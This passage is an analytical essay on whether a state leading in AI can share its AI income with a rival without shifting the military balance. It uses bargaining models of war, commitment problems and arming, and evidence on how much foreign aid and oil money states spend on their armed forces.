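# Can AI wealth be shared without sharing military power?

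## What is being divided, and what conversion means

Several proposals for preventing a race to build advanced AI (systems that would outperform people at most mental work) depend on sharing the income from AI. In the simplest version, the leading state promises its main rival a fixed share of its AI income, say a fifth every year, and in return the rival stops trying to catch up. The leader gains time to develop the technology carefully, and the rival grows richer without entering a race that it might lose and that might end badly for everyone. Today the two states would most likely be the United States and China.

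A finance ministry can spend AI income on pensions or on missiles, and an AI system that writes payroll software can also look for security flaws in another country's power grid. Conversion means turning income, labour or research capacity into the ability to defeat, threaten or pressure others. If the rival converts little of its share, or converts it slowly and in plain view, the leader can share the wealth and leave the military balance roughly unchanged. If the rival converts much of its share quickly, the leader is helping to arm it with each transfer. The leader can also convert the four fifths it keeps.

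Money looks easy to divide because it comes in small units, and a fifth of an income is worth having no matter who holds the rest. Military supremacy is a comparison between states, so no state can hold a fifth of it. Negotiators have long used money to settle quarrels over things that are hard to divide. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that side payments can in principle make any dispute divisible. It gives the examples of the United States buying Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and of President McKinley looking into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

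If Spain had sold Cuba, it could still have kept the money. Some strategists expect a long lead in AI to bring more power than gaining a province would. They expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to below a disastrous level. They add that rivals may fear it anyway, and that this fear could tempt them into a preventive attack. A state that stays out of the race in return for a yearly payment has to ask how it would collect that payment ten years later from a partner that no longer needed its consent for anything.

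### Benefit sharing and power sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) examines what the US government could offer other states in exchange for restraint, and distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives other states access to AI's gains without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. It includes monetary aid, electricity grids, new medicines, disaster insurance and monitored access to AI models. Power sharing gives them gains or control rights that do change the balance. It includes offensive military technology, a veto over how the leading state develops or deploys its AI, and the weights of a frontier model (the trained numbers that make up the system, which anyone who has them can copy and run).

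Justen admits that the line between benefits and power is blurry, and gives financial investment as an example. An investment is a clear case of a benefit, but one that is very lucrative and impossible to take back starts to look like power. The recipient can use the money to pay for an army or its own AI programme, and the giver has no way to repossess either.

The definition also leaves open which balance of power to use as the baseline. Suppose two states each have an income of 100, and the leader gives its rival a fifth of whatever income it gains from AI. If AI adds 100, the incomes become 180 and 120. If it adds 1,000, they become 900 and 300. In the second case, the rival is much stronger than it would be without the payment, when the incomes would be 1,100 and 100, but it has still fallen from parity before the deal to a third of the leader's income. The leader could honestly call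 this sharing power, while the rival calls it surrender in return for an allowance. How much either view matters depends on how much of the income turns into military force.

Benefits alone may not be enough to secure a rival's restraint. Justen argues that a state that gives up its own advanced AI programme might want power in return, because otherwise the leader could later break the deal, keep sole control of the technology and leave its partner with little to show for the sacrifice. But a share large enough to secure the rival's restraint may also shift the balance of power. The rival can trust an irrevocable payment because the leader cannot take it back, which is also why the leader should worry about making one.

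How much to give, and in what form, depends on the reason for giving. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the calls for sharing by three motives. (It uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to speed up international access to AI's gains, which includes some transfers that Justen would class as power.) The first is to support growth in poorer countries and to help workers whom AI displaces. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical: to get other states to accept safety standards, to reduce the pressure to race by making losing less harmful, to improve collective security (by sharing defensive cyber tools, for instance), and to win partners against a competitor.

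These motives conflict. Development aid can succeed without giving anyone the means to build frontier AI. Self-determination aims at that capacity, so a donor who takes it seriously wants to transfer some power. The offer of a fifth is meant to weaken the race, but Dennis and colleagues report that in formal models of AI competition, a leader who passes specific AI technology to a laggard narrows the gap and raises the laggard's chance of winning, so the laggard may enter a race it would otherwise have skipped. Cash that the recipient spends on AI could presumably have the same effect later.

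There is also a moral case for sharing, independent of strategy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, separate from any right to a say in governing it. It concedes that one of its five arguments, from human rights, seems to stop applying once people's basic needs are met. A great power that bargains for a fifth of AI income is instead asking to be paid for its agreement, and the amount depends on what it could do if it refused.

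### What a state can hand over, and what it can become

Dennis and colleagues trace the production of AI and identify three things that could be shared: the resources that go into AI systems, access to the systems, and the financial proceeds. Finer categories make it easier to judge conversion.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient then holds | A short road to force or pressure |
|---|---|---|
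| Cash | Money for any purpose | Arms, soldiers' pay, loans to client states, an AI programme |
| Goods such as food or medicine | Things to consume | Money in the budget that the goods set free |
| Revocable access to AI services | Use of a system that the provider can end at any time | Military engineering or intelligence analysis, until the provider notices |
| Model weights | A lasting copy of the system | The same work, with no provider watching |
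| Research results | Knowledge that nobody can recall | Military use of civilian findings |
| Productive plant such as data centres or automated factories | The capacity to make more | A switch from civilian to military output |

Cash comes first in the table because it is the most flexible. Dennis and colleagues list this as an advantage, since recipients may value money above goods of the same worth because they can spend it on anything. A security planner would see the same flexibility as a risk, because recipients could spend the money on weapons. Goods in kind are safer than cash only up to a point, because aid given for one purpose can free money for another, a property called fungibility. A state that receives free wheat can spend the money it would have used to buy wheat on weapons instead.

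The lower rows of the table contain dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The United States shared the civilian benefits of an earlier dual-use technology, nuclear energy, through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, and Justen notes that this may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that dual use is one reason governments control AI tightly and restrict what they share abroad.

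A share of AI wealth can be converted into weapons, intelligence (knowledge of what others can do and intend, and the means of getting it), or economic leverage. The giver may be the one who gains leverage. If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign AI service, it benefits from the service, but the provider can threaten to cut it off. Wiaterek and Snoeij object that the word "sharing" can hide this kind of dependency, and that benefit sharing on its present course is likely to strengthen the United States and China at the expense of everyone else.

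### Four quantities

Whether a share stays peaceful depends on four quantities. The fraction diverted is the part of the share, or of the money it frees, that goes to military or coercive use. The conversion lag is the time between deciding to divert a resource and having a usable capability. The marginal effect on the balance of power is how much one more dollar, machine or hour of work changes what a state could win by fighting or extract by threatening. Visibility is how likely the other side is to see the diversion, and how early.

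None of them is enough by itself to judge how dangerous a diversion is. A rival could divert half its share into shipyards, but if the ships take eight years to build and satellites can see the work, the leader has time to stop paying or to build ships too. Warning is useful only if it arrives before the lag ends, so a diversion of one per cent could be far worse if it works within a week, leaves no trace and supplies the one thing the rival was missing.

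Suppose the leader offers a choice between a food subsidy worth 100 million dollars and a million hours of AI engineering labour. At an assumed price of 100 dollars an hour, the labour is also worth 100 million dollars. It equals a year's work by 500 human engineers, each working 2,000 hours.

If the recipient would have bought the food anyway, the subsidy frees the whole 100 million, some of which may go to the armed forces, but it frees almost nothing if the food reaches people who would otherwise have gone hungry. Any freed money has to pass through a budget, a contract and usually a factory before it becomes a weapon, and the sum is small compared with a great power's defence spending, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The leader can count the grain ships and has a fair chance of noticing a new brigade, but it will struggle to trace the freed money.

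A change of instructions can raise the fraction of the labour diverted from nothing to everything. The lag depends on the task, since a search for flaws in an adversary's software might produce results within days, while people still have to build and test a missile after it is designed. The effect per hour is the hardest to guess. Five hundred engineer-years spent on the one problem holding up a weapons programme could matter a great deal. But Dennis and colleagues point out that the inputs to AI development are worth little in isolation, and similarly, a state without the data, laboratories or staff to use the results would probably get much less from them. Visibility depends on where the system runs, because a provider can inspect the work if it hosts the system but not if it has handed over the weights.

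So the labour is usually the riskier gift, though a million closely monitored hours might be converted into less military power than a subsidy for bread the state was going to buy anyway. The equal prices are also misleading, because AI labour may get cheaper. If an hour of it one day costs a dollar, the same 100 million dollars will buy as much work as 50,000 engineers do in a year, while at steady food prices it will still buy the same amount of food. A deal written in dollars therefore doesn't fix how much labour is shared. Patell and Guest similarly argue that if AI brings massive growth, promised sums that look very large today may look trivial later.

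### Why a good bargain can still fail

A state will not accept a deal that gives it less than it expects to get by fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two parties who must split 100 dollars. Either can go to war at a cost of 20 dollars to each side, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each of them on average, so both do better under any split that leaves each with more than 30. Because fighting wastes resources, some peaceful division is better for both sides, provided that they roughly agree on their chances and do not enjoy gambling. The division still depends on strength, because a party that becomes more likely to win can demand more without fighting. Conversion therefore matters even between states that never go to war.

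A deal that both sides prefer to conflict can fail because one of them would gain by breaking it later, which is called a commitment problem. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. The prospect of future dealings does not deter them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. The problem arises more slowly when one state is growing stronger than another. The rising state would willingly promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so the weakening state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

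*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that even when a prize cannot be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war, but the difficulty is keeping them. Military supremacy therefore differs from money less because it cannot be divided than because whoever gains it can stop honouring the terms on which the others conceded it. The paper also covers bargains over things that affect future bargaining power, where a concession today strengthens the adversary and leads to further demands. AI income is one of these things to the extent that it can be converted into military power.

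The simple offer therefore has a commitment problem on both sides. The rival may take the money and arm, or race in secret. The leader may stop paying once it is far enough ahead. Justen lists the usual remedies, including inspections, treaties, small reversible steps and valuables held in escrow, but doubts they would still work on a leader close to a decisive advantage, because such a leader could break nearly any commitment with few consequences. Patell and Guest add that intentions change along with the people in office, so even a sincere promise by one government is limited evidence of what the next will do.

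Others are more hopeful, because a race is dangerous even for its winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for this reason that the leading states' interests favour cooperation, once they understand the risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, includes a rough calculation. If each side values victory about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, then a perceived 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

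If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the deal is worth slightly more than keeping it, about 1.01 against 1, so the agreement holds only if catastrophe is somewhat worse than losing. If the prize is raised to three times the present balance, as a believer in decisive advantage would surely raise it, the same calculation requires the risk of catastrophe to exceed 55 per cent. The calculation also assumes that cooperating in good faith preserves the balance of power. A yearly transfer of AI income could change that balance if enough of it converts into military power, even while both sides keep their promises.

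## Bargaining models in which income buys arms

Even a government that does not want to attack anyone has to decide each year how much of its income to spend on arms. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter, where butter stands for everything else the state values. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that make this choice every year, indefinitely, and can also attack each other. War eliminates one of them. The winner takes whatever survives the fighting and, with no rival left, can stop buying arms.

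In this model, peace lasts if neither state would gain by arming heavily for a year and attacking. Powell restated the comparison in 2006. A state with income r that spends m on arms has r − m left to consume in each year of peace. If it attacks, it consumes less in the year of the war because it must buy more arms, but it has some chance of permanently gaining the surviving income of both states. In a peaceful equilibrium, attacking and staying at peace are worth exactly the same to each state. Each buys just enough arms that the other would gain nothing by attacking, because buying more would reduce its own consumption for no benefit.

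Calculating this requires a rule for turning arms into a chance of winning. The simplest is the ratio contest function, under which a side's chance of winning is its share of total arms. Suppose two states each have an income of 50, war would destroy 46 per cent of all later income, and both states value a unit of income next year at 0.9 of a unit today (their discount factor). Peace without any arms would be worth 500 to each. But a state that bought a single rifle and attacked would be sure to win, which would be worth 536, so unarmed peace would not last. If each state spends about 1.3 a year on arms, peace is worth 487. The best possible attack, in which a state raises its arms to about 24 for a year and has a 95 per cent chance of winning, is also worth 487. Each state therefore spends 2.6 per cent of its income on arms every year to deter the other from attacking.

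Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) examine when states could live in peace without arming. In the example, for this to be possible, war would have to destroy at least half of all later income.

If AI doubled both states' incomes, each would need twice the arms, because there would be twice as much to conquer. So even two states that only want to keep the peace would spend some of their AI income on arms, and a leader who took every new missile as proof of bad faith would often be wrong.

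Deterrence can also cost so much that war looks cheaper. Powell showed that if two states are very patient and spend a larger share of their joint income on arms than war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to attack, even if attacking brings no military advantage. He quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready indefinitely would push the United States into war or some kind of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment it could choose.

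### When a share of new income moves the balance

Now suppose state A has 60 units of arms and state B has 40, so B's chance of winning a war is 0.40. AI yields 150 units of new income, of which A keeps 100 and B gets 50, and each unit of income buys one unit of arms.

| AI income | A converts | B converts | A's arms | B's arms | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
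| 150 | 10% | 10% | 70 | 45 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 10% | 40% | 70 | 60 | 0.46 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 10% | 160 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 40% | 160 | 240 | 0.60 |

If both convert a tenth of their windfall into arms, B gets richer but slightly weaker, because it buys only a third of the new arms (5 of 15 units) and had 40 per cent of the old ones. If B converts 40 per cent while A stays at 10, B buys two thirds of the new arms and its chance rises to 0.46. B's share of all arms is a weighted average of its shares of the old and the new, so the balance moves towards B only if its share of the new arms is larger than its share of the old. The last two rows of the table show the same division of a windfall ten times as large. The old arms then count for less, and B ends up further behind A if both convert a tenth, but ahead of A if B converts 40 per cent.

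Under this rule, a small share looks fairly safe. If B receives a third of the AI income, it must convert income into arms at more than 1.33 times A's rate to gain on A. If it receives a fifth, as the simplest proposals offer, the threshold rises to 2.67 times. How much of a windfall states have spent on arms is an empirical question, but A would have to be much less interested in arms than B before the transfer reduced A's relative strength.

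A can also respond by arming. If B converts 40 per cent of its 50 units of income into arms, A needs 30 new units of arms, or 30 per cent of its own share, to hold the balance at 60 to 40. The two states have then spent a third of their combined AI income on arms and neither is safer, although the scheme was meant to spare them an arms race.

All these figures depend on the ratio function. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, thought it misleading to give that function a special status. It is popular largely because it is simple. One of his alternatives raises each side's resources to an exponent before comparing them. With an exponent of 2, the same 20 units of arms for B and 10 for A raise B's chance from 0.31 to 0.42, nearly twice the change in the table. With an exponent of one half, the rise is only about three percentage points. Nobody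 knows which exponent would fit a war fought with AI.

### Whether to mind a partner's gains

Scholars of international relations have long studied worries like A's, that a partner might gain more from a deal. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states judge a deal partly by the difference between their gains. He wrote a state's satisfaction as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds gaining less. With the division above, B gains 50 and A gains 100, so B values the deal at 50 − 50k. If k is greater than 1, B turns down 50 units of free income. The party with the smaller share may therefore be harder to satisfy.

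Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such worries fade as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses good bargains with one partner falls behind the states that accept them. The worries matter most when there are two rival powers and other states have little influence, which is close to the situation of the United States and China.

Powell, also in 1991, asked where k comes from. In his *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, states care only about their own consumption. If the expected losses from war are small enough that a state might choose to fight, a partner that gains more today may use that gain to attack later, and cooperation on unequal terms breaks down. If the losses would be too large, the same states accept unequal gains. Powell went further in a 1993 paper, concluding that the problem of absolute and relative gains is superfluous. This seems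 right for AI income. Whether A should worry about B's gains depends on what B can do with them and on the losses a war would bring, so there is little point in arguing about whether states are envious by nature.

Joanne Gowa made a related point about trade in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989). Trade makes both partners richer by letting each use its resources better, and either can spend the extra income on its armed forces. Free trade with an ally therefore strengthens one's own side, while free trade with an adversary helps pay for the adversary's arms, even if the two trade only civilian goods. A gift of AI income works in the same way, except that the giver gets no goods in return.

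But a state that expects to keep gaining from a partner also has a reason not to fight it. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that claim the same resource, arm, and then either fight or settle. War ends trade between them and may be destructive, but it also locks in the winner's gains and saves it the cost of arming later. If B received a yearly share of AI income that stopped when fighting started, B would lose that income by going to war, just as it would lose trade. The transfer would therefore pay for B's arms but also give B a reason not to use them.

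### Giving way a little at a time

Critics will eventually call any proposal to share AI income with a rival appeasement. Fearon's 1996 model tests whether concessions that strengthen a rival must end in war. Two states divide a territory. In each round, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. The odds in a war depend on the previous round's division, because state 1 has not had time to turn its latest gains into strength. The model's conversion lag is therefore one round. State 2 can fight now at the old odds, or concede and face worse odds in the next round.

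His Proposition 1 is that the game has a single equilibrium, in which no war occurs. In every round, state 1 demands just enough to leave state 2 indifferent between giving way and fighting, and state 2 gives way. The proof requires that neither state enjoys gambling, that they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that the odds of winning change continuously with the territory held. Under these conditions, state 1's inability to promise not to ask for more doesn't cause a war, because there is always some concession small enough to be worth making.

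State 2 may eventually disappear under this peace. When a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, state 1 takes another slice of size c(1 − d)² each round, where d is the discount factor and c is the cost of war to state 2. If d is 0.9 and a war costs as much as the benefit of holding the whole territory for one round, each slice is 1 per cent of the territory. A state that starts with half the territory loses all of it after about fifty rounds, without a battle. If territory had no effect on power, state 1 would take 10 per cent in the first round and then stop. States thus concede much more slowly when concessions affect their power, but in this case they continue until they have nothing left.

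Fearon's main theorem describes when the slicing stops. Under what he calls defence dominance, extra resources add little to a state's chance of winning when the two sides are nearly equal, and more when the division is lopsided. The states then settle near an even division from almost any starting point. Under offence dominance, when a small advantage in resources brings a large advantage in war, the state that starts clearly ahead absorbs all or nearly all of the other. He proved this for any bargaining procedure in which both sides can choose to fight in every round, provided the concessions always run in one direction. So a leader considering sharing AI income would want to know how steeply strength rises with income between near equals. If it rises gently, the leader would have less to fear from a rival's growing demands.

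War can return if giving up a small area causes a large loss of military power. Fearon's examples are a river, a mountain range or strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. The state that receives the area cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new power. War can also return if the states can divide the prize only into discrete pieces and care a great deal about the future, because even the smallest piece may then be too much to give away. Cash has neither problem, but a set of model weights, or the one research result that completes a rival's weapon, could have both.

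The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on who sets the terms. Powell pointed out in 2006 that in Fearon's version, the cost of war becomes negligible relative to the prize when the states are very patient, which makes war too easy. He instead let war destroy a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth and the state making the concession also makes the offers, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points leads patient states to war. If the state demanding the concession makes the offers, a jump of any size can still lead to war. A leader that dictates the terms of sharing could therefore tolerate some abrupt gains by its rival.

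### Why speed matters

In Powell's 2006 paper, both kinds of war, as well as preventive war, follow from one condition. Agreement must fail if power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount by which the income to be divided exceeds what both sides together could secure by fighting. The condition also covers surprise attacks, because a state that decides to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

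Suppose A and B divide an income of 1 each year. War would destroy a fraction c of it in this and every later year, and the winner would keep the rest. The discount factor is d. A's chance of winning is p this year and will be q, which is lower, from next year on. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so fighting now is worth p(1 − c)/(1 − d) to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole of this year's income, which is 1. Next year B will offer only what A could then get by fighting, q(1 − c)/(1 − d), and A values that at d times as much today. A therefore fights if

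p(1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + dq(1 − c)/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

(p − dq)(1 − c) > 1 − d.

Let d be 0.9 and c be 0.2. If A's chance of winning is 0.60, fighting now is worth 4.80 to A. If that chance is about to fall to 0.52, waiting to fight until next year is worth only 3.74 today. To keep A at peace, B would have to hand over 1.06 this year, but only 1 is available. A therefore attacks, even though both sides know that war will destroy a fifth of everything.

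If A's power falls by the same amount over two years, with an intermediate stop at 0.56, B has to pay A 0.77 in the first year and 0.74 in the second. B can afford both payments, so A's power ends up at the same level without a fight.

Growth makes this worse. If income rises by 5 per cent a year, the future is worth more, but B still has only this year's income to pay with, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 is enough to cause war. (The condition is the same, with 1.05d in place of d.) At 10 per cent growth, a fall to 0.59 would be enough. This weakens the hope that AI will make everyone too rich to fight, since the faster growth that makes sharing attractive also makes a small loss of power more harmful.

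The division of AI income in the table above falls between these cases. When B converts 40 per cent into arms and A converts 10 per cent, A's chance of winning drops from 0.60 to 0.54. If B does this within a year, A stays at peace when income is flat but fights when income grows by 5 per cent. In practice A would surely stop the payments or buy more arms before starting a war, so the example matters mainly for transfers that A can no longer stop.

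The numbers rest on strong assumptions. Both states know exactly what is coming, neither minds risk, the shift is permanent, and A can do nothing to prevent it. B cannot borrow, though a loan of 0.06 would be enough to buy peace in the first example. The most important assumption is that B, the rising state, makes every offer and so keeps everything that peace saves. This follows Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, in which war also destroys all of the current year's income. With that change, A's chance of winning has to fall to about 0.51 before A fights. In the 2006 paper, the declining state makes the offers in the preventive-war case, and A would then fight only if its chance fell below 0.28.

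Powell had doubts about how often power shifts so fast. In the chapter he observes that a state whose resources change can move spending from civilian to military uses, which offsets at least part of the effect. The strongest statistical support he found for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power limit what their successors can do. He thought this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak. The argument for slow, predictable transfers therefore rests more on logic than on evidence from wars.

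Military power might shift much faster if AI progress came in jumps. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a nation that leads in AI and one that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the laggard can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the laggard has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If an abrupt improvement would soon give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the laggard than war. The paper also mentions an intermediate case, "spiky" AI with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields such as cyber-security.

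Here the state that fears decline is the one receiving the transfer. Suppose AI yields 1,500 units, B gets a fifth, and both sides convert a tenth of their shares into arms. A then has 180 units of arms and B has 70, so B's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.28. In the example with flat income, B would fight over a fall to 0.30. A has kept its promise and has not converted an unusual proportion of its income. B is in danger because A's share is so large that a tenth of it buys far more arms than a tenth of B's. A fixed percentage of the income does not protect B unless something also limits what A does with the rest.

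### Bargaining over power itself

Thomas Chadefaux objected in *Bargaining over Power* (2011) that if fast shifts in power cause wars, a rising state could choose to rise more slowly. States have set up demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to calm their neighbours. In his model, where both sides know everything relevant, shifts in power never lead to war if states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the prize.

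The example above supports his view. If B rises so fast that A attacks, B can expect 3.2 from the war. If B spreads its rise over two years, A accepts the division and B's share is worth 5.2, so B should be eager to slow down. With growth of 5 per cent, B could avoid war by converting 28 per cent of its AI income in the first year instead of 40, because A's chance of winning would then stay just above the level at which it fights. On this view, sharing AI income requires a limit on how fast B arms, but doesn't require B to stay disarmed.

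Chadefaux also explains why states sometimes fail to agree on such a bargain. Third parties, domestic politics and fungibility can each make a state lose too much by it. Fungibility matters because a state that gives up some military power may have to give up a factory or port that it also values for other reasons. To reassure A, B might have to close a data centre where it designs medicines because it could also design weapons there.

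A speed limit also works only if A can see whether B is keeping to it. A would need to tell 28 per cent from 40 before B could turn the difference into usable force, which is harder with AI labour than with shipyards. If B can exceed the limit unseen, A cannot threaten to respond in time, and the agreement needs some other way to make promises believable. Chadefaux's argument is a strong reason to doubt that shifts in wealth must end in war, but it is weakest for the kind of resource that AI supplies.

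### Sharing discoveries instead of money

Bargaining over power can also mean helping the weaker side keep some of it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader and a laggard racing towards transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Each period, a state that pays for research may make a small discovery, and any discovery may be the breakthrough. The first state to reach it receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both sides. After each period, the leader can share some of what it knows.

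In this model, a promise of yearly payments can fail where sharing discoveries works. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the leader's research lead grows every year until the laggard can no longer catch up. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Paying everything at once doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

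The threat lasts because the leader keeps making discoveries. Each time it learns something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, and the laggard does no research of its own, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard starts racing again from a position no worse than before. If the laggard is caught doing research, the sharing ends for good. The arrangement also reduces accidents, since only the leader tries out new technology. Formal models of AI competition usually find that passing technology to a laggard encourages it to race, as Dennis and colleagues reported, but in those cases the gap narrows.

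Whether the deal is possible depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. If small advances in AI bring only modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up the race, with or without a deal. If they bring larger benefits, the laggard would always rather race than get nothing, and the leader will share only with a laggard close enough to be a threat. But a laggard that is too close would rather try to win. In one numerical example, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but the laggard breaks the deal when it is one behind and the leader breaks it when the laggard is three behind. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because they give the leader more to fear from a close race. If the everyday benefits of AI are too large, though, no deal is possible at any gap.

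Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive imperfect monitoring by either side. They compare the deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and nine have done so.

The model does not include armies, and what the leader shares has only economic uses until the breakthrough. Real AI discoveries may have military uses immediately, which would make the leader slower to share them. A more basic difficulty for sharing wealth without power is that the deal is credible to the extent that it shares power, because the leader keeps its word when what it shares preserves the laggard's ability to compete. This protection ends when the leader's next discovery is transformative AI, since the leader then shares nothing in that period and the laggard has no further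 move.

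## How much of a windfall states spend on arms

Suppose a state spends 2 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, and a rival starts sending it AI income worth 10 per cent of its GDP every year. If the state keeps its military burden (military spending as a share of GDP) at 2 per cent, spending rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent of its GDP before the transfer. If the burden doubles to 4 per cent, spending rises to 4.4 per cent. If the whole transfer goes to the armed forces, spending rises to 12 per cent.

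In the middle case, the transfer accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.4 rise in spending. The other 2.0 comes from doubling the burden, which would have raised spending to 4.0 without any transfer. Attributing the whole rise to the transfer would make it look as if the state had put a quarter of the money into arms. If the leader stopped paying, its rival would still spend twice as much on arms as before.

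The bargaining examples above use assumed figures of 10 and 40 per cent for the share of a windfall that states spend on arms. Economists have tried to measure the actual share for foreign aid and oil, and military budgets show how much states spent from ordinary economic growth.

### Foreign aid

Because money is fungible, a government can spend every dollar of a grant on hospitals, as the donor requires, while cutting its own hospital budget and spending the savings on the army. An audit of the grant may not reveal this diversion. It is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the government would have spent without the grant.

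A University of Washington study, cited in Tian and Lopes da Silva's *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (2020), found that governments cut their own health spending by 0.43 to 1.14 dollars for each dollar of health aid they received. The study could not establish where the savings went. Low-income aid recipients spent an average of 7.9 per cent of their budgets on the military between 2008 and 2017. If they had divided the savings in the same proportions as their budgets, 3 to 9 cents for each dollar of health aid would have gone to the armed forces.

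Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, tested directly whether aid raised military burdens, using data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, and found no sign that it did. They concluded that donors, who are especially sensitive to being accused of paying for armies, had managed to prevent it. Collier (2006), in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, also reported no leakage of aid into military spending. But Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, concluded that aid was fuelling regional arms races.

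The 2007 study by Collier and Hoeffler treated reverse causation differently. Donors may cut aid to a government because it is arming, so a simple comparison of aid and military spending can hide aid that leaks to the military. Collier and Hoeffler therefore predicted each country's aid from how similarly it and the five largest donors voted at the United Nations, how far apart their capitals were, and whether they shared a language or main religion. They used only this predicted part of aid, which a recipient's decision to arm should not affect. They found that extra aid worth 1 per cent of GDP raised military spending by about 3.3 per cent. Military spending averaged 3.4 per cent of GDP in the 2002 data, so about 11 cents of each aid dollar reached the military. *How foreign aid exacerbates instability around the world* (2014), a blog post from the British think tank Civitas, reports a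 similar figure from the study and adds that aid was paying for 40 per cent of military spending in Africa.

Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt the method because closeness to a donor can affect military spending in ways other than through development aid. A country close to the United States may keep a small army because it expects American protection, which would make the leak from aid into military spending look smaller than it is. Closeness may also bring military aid, which would make the leak look larger. Tian and Lopes da Silva object to five-year averages, which blur the order of events. A government setting its budget is more likely to respond to last year's aid.

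Langlotz and Potrafke instead used politics in the donor countries to estimate how aid affects military spending. Coalitions of many parties tend to spend more, including on aid, and much of the extra aid goes to countries that receive aid regularly. A change of coalition in the Netherlands, for example, has little to do with whether an African government is arming. Using data on 124 recipients between 1975 and 2012, they first estimated that 5 to 24 cents of each aid dollar reached the military. But the result depended on Liberia, which in 1994, during a civil war, spent about 30 per cent of its GDP on the military and received aid worth 27 per cent of GDP. Without Liberia, the estimates were still positive but no longer statistically significant. A clear effect remained only in some groups, notably countries that depend on aid and are prone to conflict.

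Earlier research was just as divided. Langlotz and Potrafke describe two studies, of 46 and 38 developing countries, which found that aid was not associated with higher military spending, and several studies of American aid to countries such as Israel and Pakistan which found that it was. Kono and Montinola found in 2012 that aid raised military spending in autocracies but not in democracies, though Langlotz and Potrafke have similar doubts about their method. Tian and Lopes da Silva compared 93 recipients and found that armed conflict explained much of the link between aid and military spending in the poorest countries, since war increases both the need for aid and the military budget. Governments may still divert aid in wartime, when they have the most reason to do so. Diversion can also have benefits. Hoeffler (2013), in *Can International Interventions Secure the Peace?*, cites evidence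 that aid shortens civil wars, perhaps because some of it strengthens the government's army.

On average, between zero and about a tenth of aid seems to reach the armed forces, with more in poor countries at war. A great power receiving AI income would be neither poor nor dependent, which suggests a lower figure. But donors can threaten poor governments with the loss of aid, and Collier thought in 2006 that this pressure kept the money out of military budgets. A country leading in AI that is paying its rival to stay out of a race would find it harder to object to the rival's defence budget.

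### Oil money

Oil income is more like a payment between great powers than aid is, because it is large, comes without a donor's conditions and often goes straight to the government. In *The Bottom Billion*, Collier (2008) expected Angola's government to receive about 50 billion dollars from oil in a single year. He said that adding or withholding a few hundred million dollars in aid gave donors no leverage.

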